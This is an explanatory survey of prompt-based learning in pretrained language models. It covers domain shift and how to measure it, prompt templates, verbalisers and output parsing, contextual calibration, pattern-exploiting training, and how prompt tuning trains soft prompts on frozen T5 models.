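# Prompt-based learning in pretrained language models, and how well prompt tuning holds up under domain shift

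## Pretrained language models, fine-tuning and domain shift

Prompt-based learning adapts a pretrained language model to a task by rewriting each input as text for the model to complete and reading the completion as an answer. To sort film reviews into positive and negative, for instance, one can add "It was" to the end of a review and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to "good" and "bad" as the next word. The main alternative is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on labelled examples of the task.

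Fine-tuned and prompted models often have to handle a different kind of text from the examples used to set them up. A classifier built on film reviews, for instance, may have to sort reviews of kitchen equipment. This is called domain shift, and scores usually fall when it happens. One might hope that they would fall less with prompting than with fine-tuning, especially with prompt tuning, which trains a few input vectors and leaves the model frozen.

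The evidence on domain shift is hard to interpret, partly because "prompt-based" describes different procedures. Some researchers write a prompt and train nothing, others train only the prompt, and others use prompt-based fine-tuning, which trains the whole model with a fixed template around each input. There is little reason to expect a new domain to affect these procedures in the same way. Most of the experiments also date from 2021 to 2024 and use models that are small by current standards, so their scores are better treated as a record of those models than as a guide to current ones.

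### Tokens, embeddings and pre-training

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT, a model that Google released in 2018, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. For each token, the model stores an embedding, which is a vector of several hundred numbers. The model first looks up the embeddings of the tokens in a text, and all later steps are arithmetic on vectors. The later layers accept any vector of the right length, even if it doesn't correspond to a token. Prompt tuning relies on this to give the model trainable vectors, called soft prompts, as input.

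Pre-training sets the model's weights using large amounts of unlabelled text. Part of the text is hidden and the model learns to predict it, so no one has to annotate the data. Models differ in which part is hidden during training, and this affects what a prompt can look like.

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained the model to recover a random 15% of the tokens in each passage from the words on both sides. They replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with a special mask marker, swapped 10% for random tokens and left 10% unchanged. They used this mix to reduce the mismatch with ordinary fine-tuning, where the marker never appears. A cloze prompt, which is a template with a blank for the model to fill, brings the marker back, so BERT does the task it was pretrained on. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, kept the masked-word objective and repeated BERT's pretraining while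 measuring the effects of each setting and of the amount of data. They concluded that BERT had been undertrained.

The GPT models predict the next word. Each position has access only to the tokens on its left, so a prompt for such a model has to put the response at the end. Devlin and colleagues thought this was a serious handicap, and their results at the time supported that view. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, a BERT of nearly the same size and design as the first GPT averaged 79.6, compared with 75.1 for GPT. However, nearly all large models now predict the next word.

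T5, another Google model, learns to restore missing spans of text. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced T5, gives the example "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week." The procedure replaces "for inviting" and "last" with numbered placeholders, and the model has to write out each missing span after its placeholder.

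This training causes a problem for prompting. As *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) points out, a T5 model with only this training has never read natural text without placeholders, and every output it has learned to produce begins with one. The paper, which introduced prompt tuning, therefore also tests T5 models that were trained further to continue ordinary text.

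How much pre-training helps depends on the task. The T5 paper compares its baseline model with an identical one that learned each task from scratch. Pre-training raised the average GLUE score from 66.2 to 83.3 and the score on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, from 50.3 to 80.9. It made almost no difference to English-to-French translation, where both models scored about 39.8.

### Head-based fine-tuning

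Before prompting became popular, the standard way to turn a model like BERT into a classifier was to add a new output layer, called the "head". BERT's input always starts with a special classification marker, and the last layer's vector at that position, C, serves as a summary of the whole text. If C has H numbers and the task has K classes, the head is a K × H table of weights, W. Multiplying C by W gives one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts W and all the pretrained weights to raise the probability of the correct class for each labelled example.

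Pre-training has shaped every weight in this system except those in W, which start as random numbers, so the class scores are noise at first. The head also has no connection to the names of the classes. Row one of W could stand for "positive" or for "spam", and only the labelled examples determine which. T5 avoids this problem by answering in words. When deciding whether one sentence follows from another, it outputs "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction" as text, with no new layer. Words like "good" and "bad" are already in the model's vocabulary and training data, which is the main reason to expect prompts to need fewer labelled examples.

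With two classes, the classification head on the larger version of BERT has only 2 × 1,024 = 2,048 of the model's 340 million weights, but their starting values still matter. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned that model 2,100 times on four two-class tasks, changing only the random seeds that set the head's initial weights and the order of the training examples.

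The standard deviation in accuracy between runs was about 7 percentage points on RTE, a sentence-pair task with 2,500 training examples, and about 0.3 points on SST, a set of film-review sentences with 67,000 examples. Some runs on the three smaller datasets scored close to what always guessing the most common class would achieve.

The head is not the only cause of this variation, since the order of the examples contributed about as much as the initial weights did. Every run had a new head, so the experiment doesn't show how much steadier fine-tuning would be without one. Devlin and colleagues had already seen this instability on small datasets. To deal with it, they restarted several times and kept the run that scored best on held-out examples, which itself uses up labelled data.

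### What a domain is

A domain ordinarily means a kind of text, such as newswire or biomedical questions. In their survey *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP*, Ramponi and Plank (2020) complain that the field has no agreed definition of the term. Researchers apply it to differences of topic, style, genre or register, and often to whatever dataset they happen to have. The Wall Street Journal portion of the Penn Treebank includes reviews and some prose, though almost everyone treats it as typical news text.

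Ramponi and Plank formally define a domain by its inputs alone, as the space of possible texts and the probability P(X) of each. In *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) instead define a domain as a joint distribution P(X, Y), the probability of text X occurring with label Y. Their definition is more useful for comparing experiments, since two datasets can contain very similar texts and still label them differently. Under this definition, a domain shift is any difference between the joint distribution of the source, which supplies the training examples, and that of the target, on which the model is tested.

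A joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, classify kinds of shift by which part of the data distribution changes. In covariate shift, only the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, and the right label for any given input stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do it with cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but it looks different from the photographs in the training set.

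Label shift is a change in the proportions of the labels, P(Y). Flu produces much the same symptoms in January as in July, but a patient with a fever is far more likely to have it in January. A diagnostic program trained on winter cases will therefore diagnose flu too often in summer.

Concept shift is a change in what the labels mean, so that P(Y | X) changes. The textbook's example is the name for a soft drink, which is "soda" in some parts of the United States and "pop" in others. Two text datasets would show concept shift if one labeled three-star reviews as positive and the other labeled them as negative.

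Correcting each type of shift requires different information about the target. For covariate shift, one can weight each source example by P_target(x) / P_source(x), so that examples typical of the target count for more. Estimating this ratio requires only unlabelled target texts, but the method fails if the target contains inputs that could not occur in the source.

Label shift can also be corrected without target labels, provided the distribution of symptoms within each class has stayed the same. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of patients with flu and 20% of patients without it. If it flags 55% of the patients at a new clinic, then half of the clinic's patients must have flu, since 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.55.

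Kouw and Loog conclude that adapting to concept shift is impossible without labelled target data. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an extreme example in which the photographs stay the same but every cat now counts as a dog and vice versa. No one could detect this change from the unlabelled photographs alone.

Real shifts tend to mix the types. Moving from one sentiment dataset to another may change the vocabulary, the share of positive reviews and the annotators' instructions together, so a lower score on the second dataset does not show which change caused it. Two domains can also contain the same groups of examples in different proportions, which *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists as sub-population shift.

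### Generalising to a domain and adapting to it

Experiments on domain shift also differ in how much target data the method can use. In domain generalisation, the method has no access to target data. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) describes the aim as learning, from one or several related source domains, a model that does well on domains absent from training. In domain adaptation, the method trains on labelled source data and also has access to target data, usually unlabelled. *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025), a survey of work on CLIP, a model that links images and text, makes the same distinction.

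In Kouw and Loog's example, a hospital buys a new MRI scanner whose images look slightly different from the old one's, so software trained on the old images does worse. Adjusting the software with a batch of unlabelled scans from the new machine is adaptation, while a manufacturer that has to ship software for scanners nobody has built yet needs generalisation.

The terminology is not fully settled. Some work on adaptation also assumes a few labelled target examples, and Ramponi and Plank use "domain generalization" for building one system for several known targets, reserving "out-of-domain generalization" for unknown ones. Checking what data a study used is safer than relying on its label. A researcher who tries twenty prompts and keeps the one that scores best on labelled target examples has used target data, even if the model's weights have not changed.

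For a pretrained model, an "unseen" target domain is normally one that was absent from the training for the task. The pre-training text may well have included plenty of material from that domain. BERT, for example, was pretrained on all the prose of English Wikipedia, so a BERT classifier tested on Wikipedia passages has already been trained on text from that domain, even if none of it appeared in the task training.

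### Source drop and target drop

The usual way to measure the damage from a shift is to subtract the score on the target from the score on the source. Calderon and colleagues call this the source drop and argue that it can mislead. They propose a second measure, the target drop, which starts from the score that the same kind of model reaches when it both trains and tests on the target:

Source drop = (train on source, test on source) − (train on source, test on target)

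Target drop = (train on target, test on target) − (train on source, test on target)

Their illustration has three domains. A model trained on domain A scores 90 there and 75 on both B and C, so the source drop is 15 in each case. A model trained on B scores 80 on B, and a model trained on C scores 70 on C. Compared with these models, the model from A does 5 points worse on B and 5 points better on C, although the equal source drops would normally suggest that it copes equally badly with both. The last row of the table, also from their example, shows the reverse situation.

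| Trained on | Tested on | Score | Source model at home | Target model at home | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 75 | 90 | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| A | C | 75 | 90 | 70 | 15 | −5 |
| C | A | 80 | 70 | 90 | −10 | 10 |

The two measures differ by the gap between the two home scores. For the move from A to B that gap is 10, and 15 = 5 + 10. For A to C it is 20, and 15 = −5 + 20. A large source drop may therefore mean only that the new domain is harder for any model, including one trained on it. In the move from C to A, the score rises by 10 points, so it is easy to miss that a model trained on A would have scored another 10 points higher.

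A model trained on another domain can do better on the target domain than a model trained there. Noise can produce this result, but Calderon and colleagues also suggest a mechanism. A model trained on elementary mathematics may solve the easy warm-up questions in a graduate-level set, while a model trained only on the graduate problems may never learn the basics because those problems are too hard.

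If every domain in a study serves as both source and target, the source drop and the target drop have the same average, because each home score enters both sums equally often. In the example, both average 2.5 over all six possible moves. Over only the three moves to a harder domain, the source drop averages 15 and the target drop under 2. A study that picks difficult targets and reports only the source drop will therefore make almost any method look fragile.

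Measuring the target drop requires enough labelled target data to train a second model, which people facing a domain shift usually lack. If that model were trained on only a few hundred target examples, it would score low on the target domain and make the drop misleadingly small. Calderon and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every domain within a task the same number of training examples. They also kept the label proportions nearly equal across domains, so their large study mostly leaves out label shift.

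Neither drop measures how good a method is. Suppose fine-tuning scores 90 on the source domain and 80 on a new domain, while a frozen model with a tuned prompt scores 78 and 76. The prompt has a much smaller source drop, 2 points against 10, but fine-tuning is still the better choice for the new domain.

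## The three steps of prompting: inserting the prompt, generating a response, mapping it to an answer

*Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the early work, divides prompt-based learning into three steps: prompt addition, answer search and answer mapping. In the survey, "answer" means the text the model fills in rather than the final label, so "response" is a less confusing word for it.

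### Inserting the prompt

A prompting function takes an input x and returns a prompt x′. It usually uses a template, a fixed string with a slot [X] for the input and a slot [Z] for the response. A template for product reviews might be "[X] It was [Z]." For the input "The battery died in a week.", the function returns "The battery died in a week. It was [Z]."

The number of slots depends on the task. A translation template such as "Finnish: [X] English: [Z]" has one input slot and one answer slot, but comparing two sentences takes two input slots. *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (Schick and Schütze, 2020) turns the pair "Mia likes pie" and "Mia hates pie" into "Mia likes pie? [Z], Mia hates pie." The model then chooses "Yes" or "No" for the blank.

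This is a cloze prompt, which suits a masked model such as BERT. A next-word model needs a prefix template, where the whole input comes before the response. For the battery review, this only means dropping the final full stop, so the model receives "The battery died in a week. It was" and continues from there.

### Generating a response

Answer search looks for the response that makes the completed text most probable:

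ẑ = argmax P(x′ with z in its slot), over all z in R

Here R is the set of permitted responses. In translation, R contains every possible string, and one can sample a response from the model's distribution instead of taking the most probable one. In classification, R is usually a short list of label words. Liu and colleagues give the example of "excellent", "good", "OK", "bad" and "horrible" for a five-point sentiment scale.

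For a next-word model with the slot at the end, the probability of the completed text is P(x′) · P(z | x′). P(x′) is the same for every candidate response z, so we only need to compare P(z | x′), the probability of each response given the prompt. A masked model scores each word in its vocabulary for the blank, and we compare the scores of the label words.

Suppose that the model gives "good" a score of 1.2 and "bad" a score of 3.0 in "The battery died in a week. It was [Z]." Schick and Schütze convert such scores into probabilities with a softmax over the label words alone:

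p(bad) = e^3.0 / (e^1.2 + e^3.0) = 20.09 / (3.32 + 20.09) ≈ 0.86

The rest of the vocabulary has no effect on this number. It would still be 0.86 if the model had scored "terrible" or "disappointing" higher than either label word. It would also be about 0.86 if the model's full distribution gave "good" 6% and "bad" 36%, or 0.01% and 0.06%. In the latter case, the model gave almost all its probability to other words, so the 0.86 is based on two very small probabilities.

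Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* that this often happens when a prompt neither states the task nor lists the possible labels. In their experiments, the probability of the label words correlated with accuracy at up to 0.757, so it is worth checking before trusting a restricted softmax.

Long responses tend to get lower probabilities than short ones, because the probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A common remedy is to average the log-probabilities per token. In *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021), averaging raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 57.6% to 77.2% on HellaSwag, where the model has to choose the right continuation of a passage, but lowered it from 73.5% to 67.0% on an easy set of school science questions.

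### Mapping the response to an answer

In translation the response is already the answer, but in classification a verbaliser links each class to a label word, for instance positive to "good" and negative to "bad". Schick and Schütze's verbaliser gives every class exactly one word.

A verbaliser can also map several words to one class. *OpenPrompt* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2021), which describes a software library for prompting, gives an example with "good", "wonderful" and "great" for positive and only "bad" for negative. One then has to decide how to combine the words' scores. If "wonderful" scores −1.0 and "great" scores 0.9 in the battery example, adding the probabilities of the positive words gives a negative probability of 20.09 / (20.09 + 3.32 + 0.37 + 2.46) ≈ 0.77. Averaging the three positive scores first gives the positive class a score of 0.37 and raises the negative probability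 to 0.93. Adding favours classes with long word lists, while averaging penalises a class that includes an unlikely word. Longer lists can still be useful, since reviewers of films and of kitchen equipment may not use the same words for praise.

Chat models usually reply in free text, so a parser has to extract the label. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, describe the parser as a function that maps any output string to one of the labels or to a failure value. They asked five chat models to sort 200 news articles into four categories and reply with only the category name.

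The original parser returned the first category on its list that appeared anywhere in the reply. It had trouble with explanatory sentences and with variants such as "Science & Technology". Its replacement searches for text patterns and allows for such variants. The original parser reportedly understated Llama 3.3 70B's score by up to 206%, which implies that the corrected score was as much as three times the original for the same replies.

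The new parser still returns the first category it finds, so it would read "not Sports but Business" as Sports. Pecher and colleagues are more cautious and assign no label when a reply contains more than one. Parsers can also work better on some models than on others. *ABCD* (2026) describes one that looks for "answer is" and tries looser patterns if that fails. The first pattern worked on over 95% of replies from most models, but on only about 70–80% of replies from two DeepSeek models. A comparison that used this pattern alone would count many of the DeepSeek replies as wrong because of their format.

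Constrained decoding avoids parsing by blocking every token that is not a valid label. For a program that sorts the parts of web pages, *AICC* (2025) restricts the model to the tokens "main" and "other" at each decision. This is again a restricted softmax, and it has the same weakness. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) uses constrained decoding if twelve text patterns fail to match, which forced the model to produce a valid label even when the text before it made no sense.

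### In-context learning and sensitivity to the prompt

A prompt can also contain a few solved examples. A typical prompt in *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) lists "Subpar acting." with the label "Negative" and "Beautiful film." with the label "Positive", then gives "Amazing." and leaves the label blank. In this method, called in-context learning, the examples affect only the current prediction. The model's weights stay the same, so no training run is needed, but each example lengthens the prompt, so a large training set will not fit.

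Accuracy can depend heavily on details that seem irrelevant, such as the order of the examples in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues gave a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters four labelled film-review sentences in every possible order. With one set of examples, accuracy ranged from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%. In another case, reversing the order of just two examples lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%.

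They traced much of this to two biases: GPT-3 tended to repeat labels that were frequent in the prompt and labels that came near its end. When three positive examples came before one negative example, the model called nearly 90% of the test sentences negative.

Formatting also affects accuracy. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the separator between the examples in the prompt shifted accuracy by up to 30 points.

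Pecher and colleagues argue that vague prompts cause much of this sensitivity. They tested five models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, with ten wordings of each kind of prompt. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20–30% between wordings when the prompt contained no instructions, and by 2–3% on average when it did. But on a news-classification dataset, all the models were less accurate with instructions than with minimal prompts when the researchers compared label-word probabilities. Combining solved examples with an instruction-tuned model removed most of the variation.

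More examples are not always better. In Dwivedi and Soni's experiment, the best number of examples ranged from zero for two of the Llama models to eight for GPT-4o-mini. Even with the corrected parser, Llama 3.3 70B had a macro-F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, averaged over the classes) of 0.907 with no examples, 0.635 with two and 0.785 with five. Two examples cannot cover four news categories, and the researchers always listed the examples in order of category, so the biases that Zhao and colleagues found may explain part of the dip. The experiment used only 200 articles from one dataset, so it is better evidence against a universal rule than for any particular number of examples.

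This sensitivity makes domain shift harder to study. If a prompt scores ten points lower on a new domain but rewording it changes the score by twenty, results from a single wording are weak evidence of the domain's effect.

### Label words, synonyms and calibration

A language model tends to give high probabilities to label words that are common in ordinary text, whatever the input. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist" on a dataset with equal numbers of articles in 14 categories. How often GPT-3 predicted a category had a correlation of 0.67 with how common the category's name was on the web.

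To correct for this, they measure the model's bias with an input that has no content, such as "N/A", while keeping the rest of the prompt the same. They then divide each label's probability by the probability it received for the empty input:

ŷ = argmax P(y | x) / P(y | "N/A"), over all labels y

In their example, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a 61.8% probability when the input was "N/A". If a real review gets 55% positive and 45% negative, dividing by the "N/A" probabilities gives 0.55 / 0.618 ≈ 0.89 for positive and 0.45 / 0.382 ≈ 1.18 for negative, so the corrected prediction is negative.

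This correction, called contextual calibration, raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy on news classification without examples from 43.9% to 73.9%. On film-review sentences with eight examples, where the model already scored 95.6%, the correction made no real difference. It needs no labelled data and no text from the target domain, so it can be used even for domain generalisation.

Dividing out the model's prior for each label amounts to treating all the labels as equally common in the target data, since by Bayes' rule P(y | x) / P(y) is proportional to P(x | y). This is reasonable for a balanced benchmark but may be a poor assumption for a shop where 90% of the reviews are positive.

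Another problem is that several strings can express the same answer. Holtzman and colleagues give the example of a question about what someone should use to submerge himself in water, with "whirlpool bath" and "puddle" among the options. A model may assign most of the probability to "bathtub", which isn't an option, and leave "whirlpool bath" with less than "puddle". Their remedy also divides the option's probability by a baseline, here its probability after a short, generic phrase such as "the answer is:". This raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on the easy school science questions mentioned earlier.

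Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) show in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that competition from synonyms cannot change the prediction if the probability outside the options is smaller than the gap between the top two. For example, "whirlpool bath" might have a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, with all other strings sharing the remaining 0.10. Even if that whole remainder belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the option would reach only 0.45 and still lose.

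Listing the options in the prompt and adding solved examples usually keeps synonyms from affecting a model's predictions. With two examples and an instruction-tuned model, synonyms could have affected at most 5% of predictions on each of the three datasets. Holtzman and colleagues' correction generally lowered accuracy for models that benefited from seeing the options. However, showing the options hurt some models trained only to predict the next word.

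### What each arrangement trains

The same three steps can work with a model that has had no training on the task or with one whose weights have all been fine-tuned for it. The table compares the main prompting setups with head-based fine-tuning, which uses no template or label words.

| Arrangement | Use of labelled examples | What changes | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt | None, or a few to choose the wording | Nothing | Frozen |
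| In-context learning | A few appear in the prompt | Nothing | Frozen |
| Discrete prompt search | Compare candidate wordings | The words of the prompt | Frozen |
| Prompt tuning | Train the soft prompt | A few input vectors | Frozen |
| Prompt-based fine-tuning | Train the model behind a fixed template | All the model's weights | Trained |
| Head-based fine-tuning | Train the model and a new output layer | All the model's weights and the head | Trained |

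Liu and colleagues sort methods by which parameters they update, so they class both AutoPrompt, which searches for prompt words automatically, and hand-written prompts for GPT-3 as "tuning-free". The two are quite different for domain shift, because AutoPrompt fits the wording to labelled examples from a particular domain. They also list methods that train a soft prompt and the whole model together.

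These differences affect what a drop in score means. A prompt written without labelled data has no source domain, so a model "trained on the source" is the same as one "trained on the target". The target drop is then zero by definition, and the source drop only measures how much harder one domain is than the other. If the solved examples or wording come from a source domain, both drops can reflect that choice.

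### Prompt-based fine-tuning and the value of a prompt

Schick and Schütze proposed pattern-exploiting training (PET), the method that made prompt-based fine-tuning well known. They motivated it with three short reviews. "This was the best pizza I've ever had" has one label, "You can get better sushi for half the price" has another, and the reader has to label "Pizza was average. Not worth the price." The two labeled examples do not show whether the labels concern the food or the price. Someone who knows that the task is to identify comments about prices can answer immediately, and a template can supply that kind of information.

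PET starts with several templates for the same task. For restaurant reviews with one to five stars, these include "It was [Z]." before the review and "All in all, it was [Z]." after it, with label words from "terrible" to "great". The researchers fine-tune a separate copy of the model for each combination of template and verbaliser, adjusting all its weights to raise the restricted-softmax probability of the correct label word. To keep the model from forgetting how to predict text, they mix in the original masked-word objective:

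L = (1 − α) · L_label + α · L_mask, with α = 0.0001

The weight is tiny because the masked-word loss is typically much larger than the label loss. The fine-tuned prompted models then jointly label a large set of unlabelled texts, giving each text a probability for every class. PET's final classifier is a new model with an ordinary classification head, trained on those probabilities.

The table gives accuracy for RoBERTa-large on four tasks, averaged over three runs. Yelp is the restaurant task, AG's News and Yahoo are topic classification, and MNLI involves judging whether one sentence follows from another. The MNLI column uses the version of the test with texts from the same sources as the training data.

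| Labelled examples | Method | Yelp | AG's News | Yahoo | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Head-based fine-tuning | 21.1 | 25.0 | 10.1 | 34.2 |
| 10 | PET | 52.9 | 87.5 | 63.8 | 41.8 |
| 100 | Head-based fine-tuning | 53.0 | 86.0 | 62.9 | 47.9 |
| 100 | PET | 61.9 | 88.3 | 69.2 | 74.7 |
| 1,000 | Head-based fine-tuning | 63.0 | 86.9 | 70.5 | 73.1 |
| 1,000 | PET | 64.8 | 86.9 | 72.7 | 85.3 |

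The four tasks have five, four, ten and three classes, so head-based fine-tuning with ten examples did no better than guessing. With the same ten examples, PET was far ahead on the topic tasks. By 1,000 examples the gap had closed on AG's News and remained large only on MNLI. However, PET also learned from unlabelled texts and a group of models, so the table does not show how much the templates contributed.

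Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, isolated that contribution by fine-tuning RoBERTa-large with a head and with a template, without unlabelled data or ensembles. Their training sets ranged from ten examples to the full dataset, and they ran each setting four times, for 1,892 runs in all. They then compared the two methods' curves of accuracy against number of examples. They computed the area between the curves over the range of accuracy that both methods reach, and divided it by the height of that range. The result is the average number of extra examples that head-based fine-tuning needs to match the prompt.

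On MNLI, a prompt was worth about 3,500 examples, under 1% of the dataset's 392,702. It was worth about 750 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and 280 on RTE, a small sentence-pair task. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it was worth about −420, so head-based fine-tuning did better. These figures come from the best template for each task, which slightly favors prompting.

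They also replaced label words such as "yes" and "no" with random first names, which have no connection to the classes before training. On MNLI, prompts with these meaningless label words kept nearly all their advantage over a classification head, which was still equivalent to about 3,350 examples. On CB, which has only 250 examples, the advantage fell from 90 examples to 12. The meaning of the label words seems to matter most when there is very little data, since with more examples the model can learn an arbitrary mapping.

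In most of Le Scao and Rush's tests, the choice of template made little difference, usually less than random variation between runs. The accuracy of frozen GPT-3 models, by contrast, could change by dozens of points with the format of the prompt. Fine-tuning evidently lets a model adapt to a mediocre template. It also fits all of the weights to the source domain, and because Le Scao and Rush trained and tested on the same datasets, their estimates do not show how much a prompt would help on a new one.

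### Common practice in 2025 and 2026

Most people now use prompts with models that they do not train. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) surveyed developers of AI agents, systems in which a language model uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks. The study ran from April to November 2025, and its main results come from 86 systems in production or pilot use and 20 interviews. About 70% of the teams used off-the-shelf models without changing the weights, and 79% relied on prompts written by hand. Interviewees said that prompting needed less data and coped better with model upgrades. The respondents came largely from the researchers' own networks and events, so the percentages are rough, and agents differ from the classification tasks in most studies of domain shift.

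Commercial fine-tuning services have also become harder to access. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, and on July 2 to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Remaining customers can start new training jobs only until January 6, 2027, according to a company email quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum.

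Anyone who has a model's weights can still use prompt-based fine-tuning and prompt tuning. Prompt tuning depends on that access because an interface that accepts only text cannot take a soft prompt.

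## How prompt tuning trains a soft prompt and leaves the model frozen

Anyone who has a model's weights can feed it vectors directly instead of tokens from its vocabulary. Prompt tuning trains a few such vectors on labelled examples and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Brian Lester, Rami Al-Rfou and Noah Constant of Google Research introduced the method in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*. Several other groups published related methods around the same time, and theirs is the simplest.

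### The training procedure

A T5 model turns a text of n tokens into a matrix X with one row per token and e columns, where e is the length of an embedding. Prompt tuning puts a second matrix, P, on top of it. The p rows of P also have length e, and together they are the soft prompt:

input = [P; X], a matrix with p + n rows and e columns

If a review has eight tokens and the soft prompt has five vectors, the largest T5 (e = 4,096) receives a 13 × 4,096 matrix instead of an 8 × 4,096 one. The model then runs as usual. In each layer, an operation called attention updates the vector at every position using information from other positions, so the five extra vectors can affect how the model processes every word of the review.

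There is no template around the input and no short list of permitted label words. The model has to write the right label, such as "entailment", as text. Training looks for the soft prompt that makes the correct responses most probable:

P* = argmax Σ log Pr(y | [P; X]), over all p × e matrices P

The sum runs over the labelled examples, and y is the correct response to each. In outline, the training loop is:

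```
P = starting matrix with p rows and e columns
freeze every weight in the model

repeat 30,000 times:
    draw 32 labelled examples
    for each example (text x, correct response y):
        X = embeddings of the tokens in x
        loss = -log Pr(y | [P; X])        # runs the frozen model
    G = gradient of the average loss with respect to P
    P = optimiser step on P, using G and a learning rate of 0.3

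keep the version of P that scored best on the development set
```

For each number in P, the gradient G has an entry that shows which way to change it to lower the loss. The software calculates G by working backwards from the response through every layer to the input, so each step still involves the whole model. Prompt tuning then changes only P, whereas fine-tuning would change the weights in those layers. On BoolQ, the set of yes-or-no questions, a 100-vector prompt for the largest T5 took almost four hours on 16 of Google's TPU v3 chips to get within 1% of its usual final score, while a single-vector prompt took 21 minutes.

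The largest T5 model, T5-XXL, has about 11.1 billion weights. A prompt of five vectors contains 5 × 4,096 = 20,480 trainable numbers, or one for every 540,000 frozen weights. The default prompt of 100 vectors contains 409,600, which is 0.0037% of the model's total. At four bytes per number, that prompt takes up 1.6 MB, while another copy of T5-XXL takes up 42 GiB.

Because the model stays frozen, one copy can serve many tasks. It can even process inputs for different tasks in the same batch, since only the soft prompt at the start of each input is specific to the task. An ensemble of prompts also needs only one copy of the model. Lester and colleagues trained five prompts for each task in SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, using one copy of T5-XXL. Single prompts scored 90.5 on average, the best prompts scored 91.0, and a majority vote among all five scored 91.3.

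### Prompt tuning against fine-tuning at different model sizes

The main experiment compared prompt tuning with fine-tuning on SuperGLUE, using T5 models of five sizes, from 77 million to 11 billion weights. Fine-tuning scored higher with the smaller models, and the gap shrank as the models grew. At 11 billion weights, prompt tuning matched the stronger of two fine-tuning baselines, a model trained on all the tasks together. The researchers used development-set scores to decide when to stop training and then reported scores on those same sets, so the figures for prompt tuning are probably a little high.

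They also compared it with GPT-3, which scored 71.8 with 175 billion weights and a few solved examples in its prompt. A prompt-tuned T5 with 783 million weights did better. This advantage comes more from labelled data than from soft prompts, because prompt tuning learned from as many as 100,730 examples per task, while GPT-3 had only the examples that fitted in its prompt.

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *P-Tuning v2*, repeated the comparison with fine-tuning on other models. The table gives accuracy on BoolQ. The last column shows their own method, which trains vectors at every layer.

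| Model | Weights | Fine-tuning | Prompt tuning | P-tuning v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 335 million | 77.7 | 67.2 | 75.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 86.9 | 62.3 | 84.8 |
| GLM-xlarge | 2 billion | 88.3 | 79.7 | 87.0 |
| GLM-xxlarge | 10 billion | 88.7 | 88.8 | 88.8 |

About 62% of the development questions in BoolQ have the answer "true", so the soft prompt for RoBERTa did no better than answering "true" every time. By 10 billion weights the gap had disappeared, as it had with T5. The models in this table differ in design as well as size, so the T5 series is better evidence that size matters. But both sets of models show the same pattern, which makes it less likely that the result is specific to T5.

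The evidence that prompt tuning matches fine-tuning at 10 billion weights comes mostly from classification tasks. Liu, Ji and colleagues also tested prompt tuning on SQuAD, where the model marks the answer inside a passage. With RoBERTa-large, fine-tuning reached an F1 score (which gives partial credit for overlapping answers) of 94.6, and prompt tuning reached 12.0. They ran this test only on models of up to 750 million weights, so it's unclear whether a larger model would have closed the gap.

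### Prompt length, starting values and extra pre-training

Lester and colleagues then varied one setting at a time. They tried prompts of 1, 5, 20, 100 and 150 vectors. For most model sizes, one vector was much too short, 20 gave a large improvement, and longer prompts added little. Prompts of more than 100 vectors seemed to hurt the larger models slightly. T5-XXL did well even with a single vector, which has 4,096 trained numbers.

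They also compared three ways of choosing the starting values of P: random numbers, the embeddings of common words, and the embeddings of the class names. Class names worked best and random numbers worst. The differences were large for small models and disappeared at T5-XXL.

The third setting was the extra training that teaches T5 to continue ordinary text without placeholders. By default it lasted 100,000 steps, a tenth of the original pre-training. This training happens once, and the resulting model can be used for any number of tasks.

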